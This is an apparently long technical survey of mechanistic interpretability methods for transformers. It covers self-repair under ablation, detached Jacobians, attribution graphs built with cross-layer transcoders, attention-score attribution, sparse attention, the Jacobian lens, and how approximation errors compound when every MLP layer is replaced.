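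Edin and colleagues measured how often this happens by searching the most influential 1% of attention weights for cases where two or more positions received over 1% of a head's attention and contributed almost equally. They found such cases in every input, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, ablating the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than ablating each separately and adding the effects.

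Their remedy, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), leaves the model's ordinary run alone and changes the backward pass, which computes gradients from the output back to the input:

- At each softmax, GIM recomputes the weights after dividing the scores by 2. This spreads weight to positions with different values, so the differences in the sum no longer all vanish.
- GIM treats σ as a constant, which removes the compensation due to normalization.
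- Where the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the same input, GIM halves the gradient. Suppose the two quantities are 4X and 5X, with X = 3. Their product is 180, so setting X to zero removes 180. The ordinary gradient multiplied by 3 gives 360, because it counts X once through each factor.

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on a benchmark that scores how well the selected parts of a model preserve its behaviour. GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier method with results on every task and 0.93 for the plain gradient method that GIM modifies. On the benchmark's second measure, for which they discarded the attributions' signs, GIM did about as well as the best earlier gradient methods. These scores measure how well GIM chooses circuits, not how accurately it estimates individual patching effects.

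The softmax correction was the new idea, but it doesn't seem to be the main source of the gains. When the researchers removed one change at a time in tests that attributed predictions to input words, removing the halving usually hurt results much more than removing the softmax correction. Unlike an ordinary ablation, GIM estimates what would happen if all the interacting scores changed together. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that this is the wrong estimate when an intervention would change only one score.

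### Normal working or a side effect of ablation

Models never lose components in ordinary use, so it is odd that they can cope with the loss. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks components, which would favour networks that can tolerate the damage. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* started from the assumption that the repair was intentional, but found that part of the effect came from normalization. The paper suggests that other instances may also be accidents, caused by activations that no real input would produce.

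But much of the mechanism behind self-repair also operates on ordinary inputs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers write on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, layers tended to write partly against the layer just before, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite directions). Scaling the earlier layer's output up or down made the next layer's opposition rise or fall almost in proportion. GPT-2 has well-documented backup heads but doesn't show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain all self-repair.

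Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested whether later parts of a model switch on when a signal disappears or respond to it all the time. A switch would behave like B = max(0, 1 − A), where B stays at 0 until A falls below 1. They had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the verdict. They then moved these neurons in steps from their values on one statement to their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer.

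Ahmad and colleagues found no sign of a switch that turns compensation on. Of 81 later units (neurons or other single directions that a layer writes), 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those moved against the signal. The responses were nearly linear, and lines fitted to three of the steps predicted the steps in between with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. They conclude that the opposition is always present and that an ablation only releases it. This would also explain some of the noise in earlier studies, because the amount of signal an ablation removes varies with the prompt and with whether the replacement is zero, an average or a value from another text. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response in this experiment, perhaps because reversing a signal need not shorten the residual stream vector as deleting it does.

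That evidence comes mainly from one task, and the researchers selected units whose weights link them to words for truth and falsehood. But seven of the ten heads they could test on GPT-2 small's name task followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the signal. The results of Gong and colleagues also fit, because their backups were already contributing 0.57 logits before the ablation and responded steadily more as more name movers were removed.

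*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* offers another explanation, that repair is part of how the model normally works. If each layer improves on the guess so far, a later head will do any job that earlier heads have left undone. As evidence, the backup heads copy names on some ordinary text, and they start copying names when given the earlier residual stream that the name movers read. However, later components don't seem to compensate for the removal of induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text.

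Which measurement to trust depends on why later components compensate. If they are reacting to impossible activations created by the ablation, the direct effect better describes what happened on the real prompt, and the ablation result is partly an artefact. Researchers can reduce the artefact by taking replacement values from real text and holding normalization fixed. If later components routinely cancel part of what a component writes, the direct effect overstates that component's influence even on the original run, and the total effect is closer to its net contribution.

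Direct logit attribution (DLA) correctly identifies the name mover heads as writers of the name, and ablation correctly shows that the model can still produce the name without them. Backup heads compensate for the loss, so someone who wants to remove an ability from a model needs the ablation result and has to find the backups as well.

Partial repair does limited harm when the goal is only to decide which components belong in a circuit. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* points out that a few components matter far more than the rest, so they usually stand out even if repair hides much of their effect. Mistakes are likely to involve borderline components, or important ones that the model compensates for so completely that ablating them seems to do nothing.

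## Holding attention and normalization fixed to make the model linear

The effects of an ablation are hard to predict because later components react to the change, often nonlinearly. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by holding the nonlinear parts of the model at the values they took on one prompt. The resulting model is linear, so its output splits exactly into a contribution from each input. But the frozen parts can't react to changes as they do in the real model.

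### Turning one run into a linear map

Most steps in a transformer multiply a vector by a fixed matrix, which is already linear. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, points out that the other steps in many current models have the form A(x) · x, where the multiplier A depends on the input x. Freezing the multiplier at its value on one prompt makes each step linear:

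- With σ frozen, normalization divides x by a constant.
- The activation function in an MLP layer multiplies x by a gate. In the Swish function, the gate is sigmoid(βx), a number between 0 and 1. With the gate frozen, the function multiplies x by a constant.
- With the attention weights frozen, a head's output is a fixed weighted sum.

The model's ordinary run stays the same. Golden marks the multipliers so that the software treats them as constants when it computes derivatives. The derivatives of the final vector with respect to the input embeddings then form one matrix for each token. Golden calls this set of matrices the detached Jacobian (a Jacobian lists the derivative of every output coordinate with respect to every input coordinate). If x_i is the embedding of token i and J_i is its matrix, the final vector y, which the unembedding turns into logits, is

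y = Σ J_i x_i

The formula works only if the model's layers have no bias terms, as in many open models. In Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, it reproduced y with a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports errors of about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic. Rounding probably explains the whole error, since the error shrinks as numerical precision increases.

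The ordinary Jacobian doesn't reproduce the output, and a single Swish unit shows why. With β = 1 and an input of 2, its gate is 0.88 and its output is 1.76.

| | Frozen gate | True derivative | Real function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slope × input, at an input of 2 | 1.76 | 2.18 | 1.76 |
| Fall in output when the input drops to 1 | 0.88 | 1.09 | 1.03 |

The frozen gate gives the right output but the wrong slope, because it ignores how the gate changes with the input. The derivative gives the right slope and predicts changes in the output better, but multiplying it by the input doesn't give the output. Normalization is a more extreme case, because doubling its input leaves its output unchanged, while the frozen version predicts that the output will double.

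Golden writes that the detached Jacobian will be "extremely different" a short distance from the input, though the paper doesn't measure how quickly it changes. Golden also argues that this may matter little, because real inputs are always words, never points between them. But changing a word also changes the input, and Golden has to compute new matrices for every sequence, so the matrices for one prompt can't be relied on to predict the output for another.

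How credit is assigned also depends on what one chooses to freeze. MLP layers in the Llama models multiply two quantities that both depend on the stream, and Golden freezes one of them. Suppose one word supplies a factor of 4 and another supplies a factor of 5. Freezing the 4 gives all the credit for the product, 20, to the second word, and freezing the 5 gives it all to the first, yet both maps reproduce the output exactly. Freezing attention weights is the same kind of choice. It gives all the credit to what a head copies and none to whatever made the head attend there.

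Golden tested the matrices on other prompts by computing them for "The Golden Gate", applying them to the embeddings of unrelated prompts, and mixing the result into a middle layer. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge". Golden takes this as evidence that the matrices capture meaning, but the paper gives only three examples. The matrices also have very few important directions, so they may add nearly the same vector to any prompt. The test is therefore weak evidence that the map describes how the model processes other text.

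### Building an attribution graph

Golden's matrices map the input words directly to a layer's output. To trace the intermediate steps, Ameisen and colleagues also freeze attention and normalization, but replace the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. This is a sparse network whose features read the residual stream at one layer and help reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

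Each feature takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder vector. If the result, called the pre-activation, is above a threshold, the feature outputs it unchanged; otherwise it outputs zero. The feature then adds its decoder vectors, multiplied by this output, to the reconstructed MLP outputs. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes activity, so only about a hundred features are active at each token, out of as many as 30 million.

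When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the top prediction matched the original model's on only 50% of test prompts. So when they study a single prompt, they add back the part of each MLP output that the transcoder failed to reconstruct, as a constant at each layer and position.

The resulting graph has a node for each active feature, token embedding, reconstruction error and output logit under study. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

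edge(s → t) = a_s × Σ (d_s,ℓ)ᵀ J_ℓ e_t

Here a_s is the source's activation, d_s,ℓ is the decoder vector it writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the target's encoder vector. The sum runs over the layers between the two features. The matrix J_ℓ adds up every route from the source's position to the target's through attention heads and the residual stream. A step through a head multiplies the vector by the head's attention weight and its OV matrix, while a step along the stream leaves the vector unchanged, apart from any fixed normalization factor. J_ℓ excludes routes through MLP layers because the graph represents them as separate edges through other features.

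The target's input from the residual stream is a sum of contributions from the embeddings, earlier features and error nodes, each passed through a fixed linear map. The dot product of this sum with e_t has one term per source, so the pre-activation is exactly the sum of the incoming edges, biases aside. This is the same algebra as direct logit attribution (DLA), applied to every feature as well as to the logits.

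For example, suppose a "Sally" feature has an activation of 4 and a head attends to its position with weight 0.8. If the decoder vector, OV matrix and encoder vector multiply to 0.5, the edge to a "say Sally" feature is 4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6. If another feature contributes 0.5 and an error node contributes −0.3, the "say Sally" feature's pre-activation is 1.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.8.

Ameisen and colleagues used such a graph to study how a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Edges run from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and from those to features that promote "DAG". The full graph is too large to read, so they remove the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by 20%, and the remaining edges no longer add up exactly.

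Even in the full graph, an edge measures only a direct effect. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) describe the edges as exact given the model's attention patterns and normalization factors. They studied how Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an" in prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the expected answer is "an accountant". Setting the features for the planned word to zero made the models less likely to choose "an" correctly, but the effect was much weaker when they froze all the other features. The features for the planned word work partly by activating others that promote the article, so a researcher has to follow paths through the graph, not just read single edges.

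### What frozen attention hides

In the "Sally" example, the attention weight of 0.8 is a constant in the edge calculation. The graph therefore shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended there, which on some prompts is the main thing a researcher wants to know.

Ameisen and colleagues give the example of "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". In the attribution graph, edges run from "Sally" features on the earlier word to the "Sally" logit. These edges are correct but uninformative. Work on smaller models suggests that an induction head attends to "Sally" because the word before it, "Aunt", matches the current word, but the graph doesn't include this influence of "Aunt". If changing the first "Aunt" to "Uncle" lowered the attention weight from 0.8 to 0.1, an edge of 1.6 would fall to 0.2,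 which you couldn't predict from the original graph.

The omission matters more when the mechanism is harder to guess. The model answers "B" when asked what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traces the answer to features on and just after the letter B in the question. It leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step affects the answer by directing attention to option B.

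Ameisen and colleagues defend freezing attention patterns because it lets researchers first work out what the model does given those patterns, and then ask how the patterns arise. They mostly chose case studies in which attention wasn't central, and they report many other prompts on which the attribution graphs were "essentially useless". Their successful case studies are therefore weak evidence about how often a graph will explain a new prompt.

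### Attributing attention scores to pairs of features

The second half of the problem also has an exact decomposition. Before the softmax, the attention score between two positions is a product of the stream at the query position, x_q, a fixed matrix, W, and the stream at the key position, x_k. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write each stream as a sum of feature vectors and multiply out:

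score = x_qᵀ W x_k = Σ a_i b_j (f_iᵀ W g_j) + terms for biases and errors

Here f_i and g_j are features at the query and key positions, and a_i and b_j are their activations. The score is the sum of these terms, each attributed to one pair of features. With a hundred active features at each position, a single score has 10,000 terms. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead look for a small number of interpretable subspaces in which aligned queries and keys produce high scores.

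Researchers also need to know which heads carried an edge, which the original graphs don't show. Two features can be connected through many sequences of heads, and the number grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues solve this by placing features in the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer and its attention part can be split exactly among that layer's heads. However, edges through MLP layers, which were linear with transcoders, no longer are. Kamath and colleagues warn that attributions through these layers may be uninterpretable or apply only very close to the prompt.

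This method explains the "Aunt Sally" completion in two steps. First, some heads carry information about "Aunt" to the word "Sally". They attend to "Aunt" because features for first names match features for titles that come before names. Then, at the final "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

To test the second step, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature on "Sally" only from the attention score calculation in a chosen set of heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads. They suspect that without freezing, later heads start attending where they previously didn't, an instance of the Hydra effect.

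For the question about World War II, some heads attend to features marking a correct answer. Moving these features from one option to another changed the model's choice. But error nodes obscured the inputs from other positions, which prevented tracing how the model had determined which answer was correct.

Another example shows how much the choice of head can matter. The model must answer yes or no when asked whether a banana is yellow or whether it is red. In both cases, strong edges run from "banana" features to features that assess the statement, and the differences between the source features don't explain the different answers. The answers differ because one set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another set does so when it doesn't. An ordinary attribution graph adds the heads together, which hides this distinction. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the inputs to these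 heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

These attributions are exact for the score, but the head uses the softmax weight. If one position has a score of 3 and the only other position has a score of 1, the first position's weight is 0.88. If the other position has a score of 5, the first position's weight is 0.12. The attribution of the first position's score is the same in both cases. Explaining the weight requires looking at the other positions too, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to identify which ones matter.

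### Training models to use less attention

Another approach is to change the model so that there is less attention to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, gave every attention connection between two positions a gate that sets the connection to exactly zero when closed. They then trained existing models to open as few gates as possible while keeping the prediction loss close to its original level.

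| Model | Connections still in use | Original loss | Target loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 0.22% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.44% | 2.25 | 2.29 |

Both models finished within 0.01 of the target. GPT-2 then averages far less than one open connection per head at each position, so a typical head has none at most positions. On specific tasks, the circuits needed to explain 90% of the model's preference for the right answer used up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components. Draye and colleagues also built attribution graphs for the sparse models. Fewer heads carried each edge, which made the responsible heads easier to identify.

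This makes the explanation simpler, but it explains the retrained model, and the original may have worked differently even if its loss was similar. Draye and colleagues trained small models to add two-digit numbers, and those trained with the sparsity penalty reached the right answers through very different attention patterns from those trained without it. The same caution applies to the GPT-2 models that Baroni and colleagues trained to work without LayerNorm. It doesn't apply if developers deploy the modified model itself. Even then, knowing which head carried an edge doesn't explain why the head attended there, so researchers would still have to analyse the attention scores.

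### Exact for one prompt or averaged over many

A map that is exact for one prompt mixes the model's general habits with the details of that prompt. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted only the general part. They developed the Jacobian lens, which estimates what words an activation tends to make the model produce, now or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, they compute

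J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final stream at the same or a later position t′. They average over positions and over 1,000 prompts. To read an activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ, apply the usual final normalization and unembedding, and list the highest-scoring words.

Unlike Golden's matrices, the lens averages over many prompts and uses ordinary derivatives, which include how attention and normalization respond to a small change. Gurnee and colleagues got qualitatively similar results when they froze the attention patterns, so averaging seems to be the more important difference for their purposes.

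Because of the averaging, the Jacobian lens isn't exact. It isn't designed to reproduce the output on any particular prompt, so its usefulness has to be tested by experiment. Gurnee and colleagues tested it on six sets of prompts that require the model to work out a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. On all six sets, it found these concepts more reliably than two earlier methods. On prompts that require several steps of reasoning, ablating the direction it identified for the concept changed the model's output about twice as much as ablating the directions from the other methods. These results are better evidence that a method will be useful on new prompts than Golden's tiny reconstruction error, which, like the DLA identity, follows from algebra alone.

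But averaging can cancel out effects that depend on context. If an activation raises a word's score by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average effect is zero, even though it has a strong effect every time. The lens is also mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers, and its basic form covers only single-token concepts.

Golden argues that the Jacobian lens helps find the variables a model represents, while an exact Jacobian for one input describes how the model computed them. This division is reasonable, but the exact Jacobian applies only to that input and depends on which multipliers Golden chose to freeze.

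### Strength of influence and the function behind it

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* raises an objection that would remain even if attribution graphs included attention, which is that explaining an attribution graph is not the same as explaining the computational graph. An attribution graph records how strongly each node influenced another on a given prompt. A computational graph specifies the function that turns a node's inputs into its output, which determines what happens when the inputs change.

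Heads or features that compute different functions can have identical edges on a given prompt. Suppose two heads both attend to "Sally" with weight 0.8 and copy the same information. The first attends to the most recent name in any text, while the second does so only if the word before the name matches the current word. Their edges on the "Aunt Sally" prompt are the same, but if the last word were "Uncle", only the first head would still copy "Sally". Two features with a pre-activation of 1.8 can also have identical incoming edges, even if their thresholds are 0.1 and 1.7. Lowering both pre-activations by 0.2 switches off only the second feature.

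Attribution graphs also usually leave out inactive features, even when the inactivity matters. Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that stay off when the model recognizes a name. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher may need to know what switched these features off.

A transcoder's encoder vectors, decoder vectors and thresholds are the same for every prompt, so the functions are arguably available. Ameisen and colleagues studied some of the fixed connections that these vectors define between features. They found, for instance, that features promoting numbers that end in 5 receive input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. But they found most of the connections hard to interpret, and the connections don't include influence that passes through attention.

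*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* adds that a transcoder's functions have a different form from those in the original network. This makes it hard to relate them to the weights that perform the computation, to know how to edit those weights, or to predict behaviour on a different kind of text. The paper instead splits the weight matrices themselves into simple pieces. Training selects pieces so that only a few are needed on each input and the output is preserved even when an adversary chooses which of the others to remove. The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and used the pieces to manually edit how it predicts emotions.

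The edit is useful evidence because it tests whether the researchers understood the computation well enough to change it, but so far this evidence comes from a very small model. The paper also includes attribution graphs between its pieces, and the distinction between influence and function applies to them too.

Ameisen and colleagues treat the mechanisms in their graphs as hypotheses to test by perturbing the original model. Its responses diverge from the frozen model's as the perturbation passes through more layers.

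## How approximation errors grow when many layers are replaced together

Transcoders that each approximate one MLP layer well can still approximate the whole model poorly when they replace every MLP layer at once. Each transcoder makes its own error, which distorts the inputs to later transcoders.

### A bound on the total error

Suppose a layer computes f and its substitute computes g. The original model feeds the layer an input u, while the model with substitutes feeds it û, which already contains some error. The error after the layer is g(û) − f(u). Adding and subtracting f(û) splits it into two parts:

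g(û) − f(u) = [g(û) − f(û)] + [f(û) − f(u)]

Here g(û) − f(û) is the new error that the substitute makes on the input it receives, and f(û) − f(u) is the old error after passing through the layer. Suppose the new error is never longer than δ, and the layer never stretches the difference between two inputs by more than a factor of K, known as its Lipschitz constant. Then

error after the layer ≤ K × error before the layer + δ

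For three layers with no initial error, this gives a total error of at most K₃K₂δ₁ + K₃δ₂ + δ₃. For any number of layers, the bound multiplies each layer's error by the sensitivities of all later layers and adds the results.

Small differences in K matter a great deal in a deep model. With 18 layers and a new error of 0.01 at each, the bound is 0.01 × (1 + K + K² + … + K¹⁷):

| K for every layer | Bound on the total error | Part due to the first layer |
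| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.0002 |
| 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 1.2 | 1.28 | 0.22 |

These are upper limits, and real errors can be much smaller. With K = 1, the total reaches 0.18 only if all 18 errors point in the same direction. If they are at right angles to one another, the total is 0.01 × √18, or about 0.04. K describes the layer's response to the worst possible pair of inputs, so a typical error may shrink even in a layer with a large K. Patrawala and colleagues found that layers in several model families partly cancel the previous layer's output, so they would probably also cancel part of an error that made that output too large.

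The real error can also exceed the bound if someone uses the wrong δ. The derivation needs the substitute's error on the distorted input û, but researchers usually measure it on the original model's activations. Transcoders train on those activations, so they may do worse on distorted ones. (The error on u can serve instead, but then K has to be the sensitivity of the substitute.)

### Worst-case errors in formal proofs

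A guarantee about a model has to hold in the worst case. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove that small transformers reach a certain accuracy. They used an explanation of how the models work to make the proofs shorter than checking every possible input. The models had a single attention head and no MLP layers, and their task was to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models did this by attending much more to larger numbers and copying what they attended to.

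Checking every input took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gave the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% over 151 trained models. A proof that used part of the explanation needed about 2²⁵ operations and guaranteed at least 95.3% accuracy. One that relied more heavily on the explanation needed about 2²¹ and guaranteed at least 70.2%. The guarantees weaken because the proof must use worst-case values for whatever the explanation leaves out.

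The head's attention scores show how such assumptions compound. A product of several matrices determines these scores, and one simple pattern, more attention to larger numbers, accounts for nearly all of the product, being about 620 times as strong as the next pattern. Replacing the whole product with this pattern therefore causes little error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the product's error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless even for a one-layer model.

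They suspect there is often no short explanation for why random errors don't accumulate across a network. If so, a proof can't rule out the worst case without doing most of the full computation. They suggest aiming for guarantees about typical cases instead. A useless bound is therefore weak evidence against an explanation, since the prover may simply not know how the errors combine.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) applies the layer-by-layer bound to a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. Instead of transcoders, the paper uses a crosscoder, a sparse network that reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared set of features. The bound was informative for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

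In that proof, part of the new error at each layer comes from features interacting inside neurons. A neuron applies a nonlinear function to the sum of its inputs, which generally differs from applying the function to each input and adding the results. The proof keeps only the largest feature at each neuron, and in an ordinary crosscoder that feature supplied 30% of the total input size. A training penalty on the other features raised that share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. The penalty shrinks δ, but not enough to give a useful bound for the full model.

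### Running a model with every MLP layer replaced

Researchers can also measure the total error directly by running the model with all of its substitutes in place. Ameisen and colleagues got the 50% agreement on their 18-layer model this way. Their largest cross-layer transcoder had an average normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5% when its inputs were the original model's activations. In the test, its own earlier errors had altered its inputs, and those errors could also change the attention layers' outputs.

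The choice of prompts probably lowered the figure. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts on which the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. This excludes easy tokens, on which the two models would presumably agree more often. Still, the model with substitutes often gives a different answer on prompts where the original is less confident, and researchers often want to explain those prompts.

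Results from an image model are similar. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations* (2026) compared cross-layer transcoders with per-layer ones, which reconstruct only the output of the layer they read from. Both kinds stayed close to the original model's performance when they replaced only the last few layers, and both did worse when they replaced all layers at every position. This fits the bound but doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because replacing all layers includes the early ones, and the paper attributes the decline to the difficulty of imitating how those layers process image patches.

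Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) used transcoders in *DifFRACT* to study FLUX.1, a transformer that generates images. With stored corrections for the transcoders' errors, their replacement model reproduces the original exactly on one input. To test their explanations, they changed a feature's activation and replaced the MLP containing that feature with a transcoder, while the rest of the generator ran as usual. These tests therefore don't show how errors would grow if all the transcoders ran together.

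Errors also vary widely between layers, unlike the constant 0.01 in the table. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. With ten active features per layer, the transcoder failed to explain 5 to 12% of the variance in the first few MLP outputs, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last layer. The largest errors therefore pass through about half of the network before reaching the output.

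Zhuo and colleagues then fixed the total number of active features but let the number in each layer vary. More features became active in the middle layers, which lowered the unexplained variance there by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. The average unexplained variance over all layers fell only from 27.6% to 27.1%.

### What error nodes correct

Ameisen and colleagues correct the approximation errors on a single prompt by adding error nodes. For a layer f with input u and substitute g, the error node is the constant r = f(u) − g(u). Adding r to the substitute's output gives exactly f(u), so the whole model matches the original on that prompt.

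The match is certain only while nothing changes. If the input becomes u + Δ, the error node still adds r, and the corrected substitute is wrong by

[g(u + Δ) − g(u)] − [f(u + Δ) − f(u)]

When the input changes, the error is the difference between how the substitute and the original layer respond. Suppose a change in input raises an MLP layer's output from 5 to 8 but raises the output of the transcoder replacing it from 4 to 6. The error node adds 1 in both cases, so the corrected output correctly starts at 5 but rises to 7 instead of 8. The next layer then receives a wrong input, and the bound applies again with this difference as the new error.

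To measure these differences, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change at a single token position in the original 18-layer model and the corrected one. They altered the activation of an earlier feature, added a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, or added a random vector. At each later layer, they compared how far the two models' activations had shifted from their unperturbed values. They froze attention patterns in both models, so the comparison leaves out any error from holding attention fixed.

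One layer after the change, the cosine similarity between the two responses was about 0.8, and the normalized squared error was about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of c have a normalized squared error of 2 − 2c, which is 0.4 when c is 0.8. So at this point the corrected model's response seems to have about the right size, and most of the error is in its direction. (Both figures are averages, so this is only a rough check.)

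The discrepancies compounded over later layers. The direction of the response became less accurate gradually, but its size could become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens because the normalization factors are frozen, so they can't increase to dampen a change that makes the residual stream vector longer.

Larger transcoders reconstructed the original activations more accurately, but they made larger errors in the size of the response and slightly larger errors in its direction. A better fit on ordinary text therefore didn't make the corrected model better at predicting the effects of changes.

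### Which predictions a perturbation can test

Another test by Ameisen and colleagues gave a more encouraging result. For each pair of features in a graph, they computed an influence score. They took the absolute values of each node's incoming edges, scaled them to sum to 1, multiplied the edges along each path from the earlier feature to the later one, and added up the products. They then ablated the earlier feature in the original model and measured the relative change in the later one. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation between the influence scores and the measured changes was 0.72.

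A rank correlation compares only the order of the effects, so it would be perfect even if every effect were ten times as large as the graph implied. Ameisen and colleagues also report that in their tests, predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change but much worse many layers later.

Part of the agreement is also nearly automatic. In the earlier example, the edge from the "Sally" feature to the "say Sally" feature was 1.6. If a researcher sets the "Sally" feature to zero and freezes attention, the input to "say Sally" falls by 1.6, because the experiment repeats the multiplication that produced the edge. Ameisen and colleagues also compute the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance and hold them fixed, so the MLP layers between the two features can't change in response. They note that a direct edge is "nearly forced" to pass such a test, and certain to pass if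 the range ends at the later feature's layer.

If a graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word, then suppressing A is bound to weaken B. Whether C and the word also weaken is more informative, because it depends on how the original model's layers respond to the change in B.

Ameisen and colleagues observed such knock-on effects when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The graph shows one pathway that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Reversing the features for a final 6 suppressed the later features for "6 + 9" and for sums ending in 5, but left the size estimate mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it were adding two numbers that end in 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for a final 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The graph seems to identify the separate pathways correctly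 but not to predict exactly what the model will do when one of them is disrupted.

The researchers' choices also made effects easier to find. They typically perturbed groups of similar features together, and they tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Setting features to zero often changed the model's output too little, so they had to use negative multiples of the original values instead. They take this as a sign that their experiments capture the mechanisms only partially. Successful tests of this kind are good evidence that a pathway exists and affects the output in the expected direction, but weaker evidence of how strong it is.

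### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders

The number of steps in a graph depends partly on the kind of transcoder. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature at each layer to carry a signal forward, while a single cross-layer feature can write to all later layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 3.7 with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder.

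To compare how much of a graph the features explain, they use the completeness score, described earlier, and a stricter replacement score. For the replacement score, imagine starting at the output and walking backwards through the graph, choosing each incoming edge with a probability proportional to its size. The walk ends at a token embedding or an error node, since neither has any inputs. The replacement score is the probability that it ends at an embedding, so that features explain the whole path. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the scores were:

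| Score | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Path length may explain why one score differs so much more than the other. If 80% of each node's input comes from features or embeddings, the probability that a path of 2.3 steps avoids error nodes is about 0.8^2.3, or 0.60. With 78% and 3.7 steps, it is about 0.40. These estimates are close to the actual scores, but the path lengths come from a different prompt, so the match is partly luck. They suggest that the cross-layer transcoder does better here mainly because its shorter paths have fewer chances to include an error node.

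Recent work reports higher scores. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B that reached replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. Zhuo and colleagues raised both scores on Qwen3-8B-Base by improving reconstruction.

But a high score doesn't mean the transcoder could replace the MLP layers. The transcoders in *CLT-Forge* explained only 70 to 80% of the variance in the outputs they were trained to reproduce. Both scores describe the original run, where error nodes supply whatever the transcoders miss, so neither measures how errors would grow without those nodes or after a change. Draye and colleagues tried to train for the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy.

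### Steps that a cross-layer transcoder can skip

Shorter paths are an advantage only if the original model uses them too. On the Copenhagen prompt, the per-layer graph contains a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer graph replaces with features in layer 1. If the model was repeating the same information, this replacement makes the graph easier to read. It also makes the graph more robust, because one missing feature in a long chain would stop a researcher from tracing the path further back.

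In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then the two groups reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph omits this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the interaction also happens in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder misrepresents how the model works.

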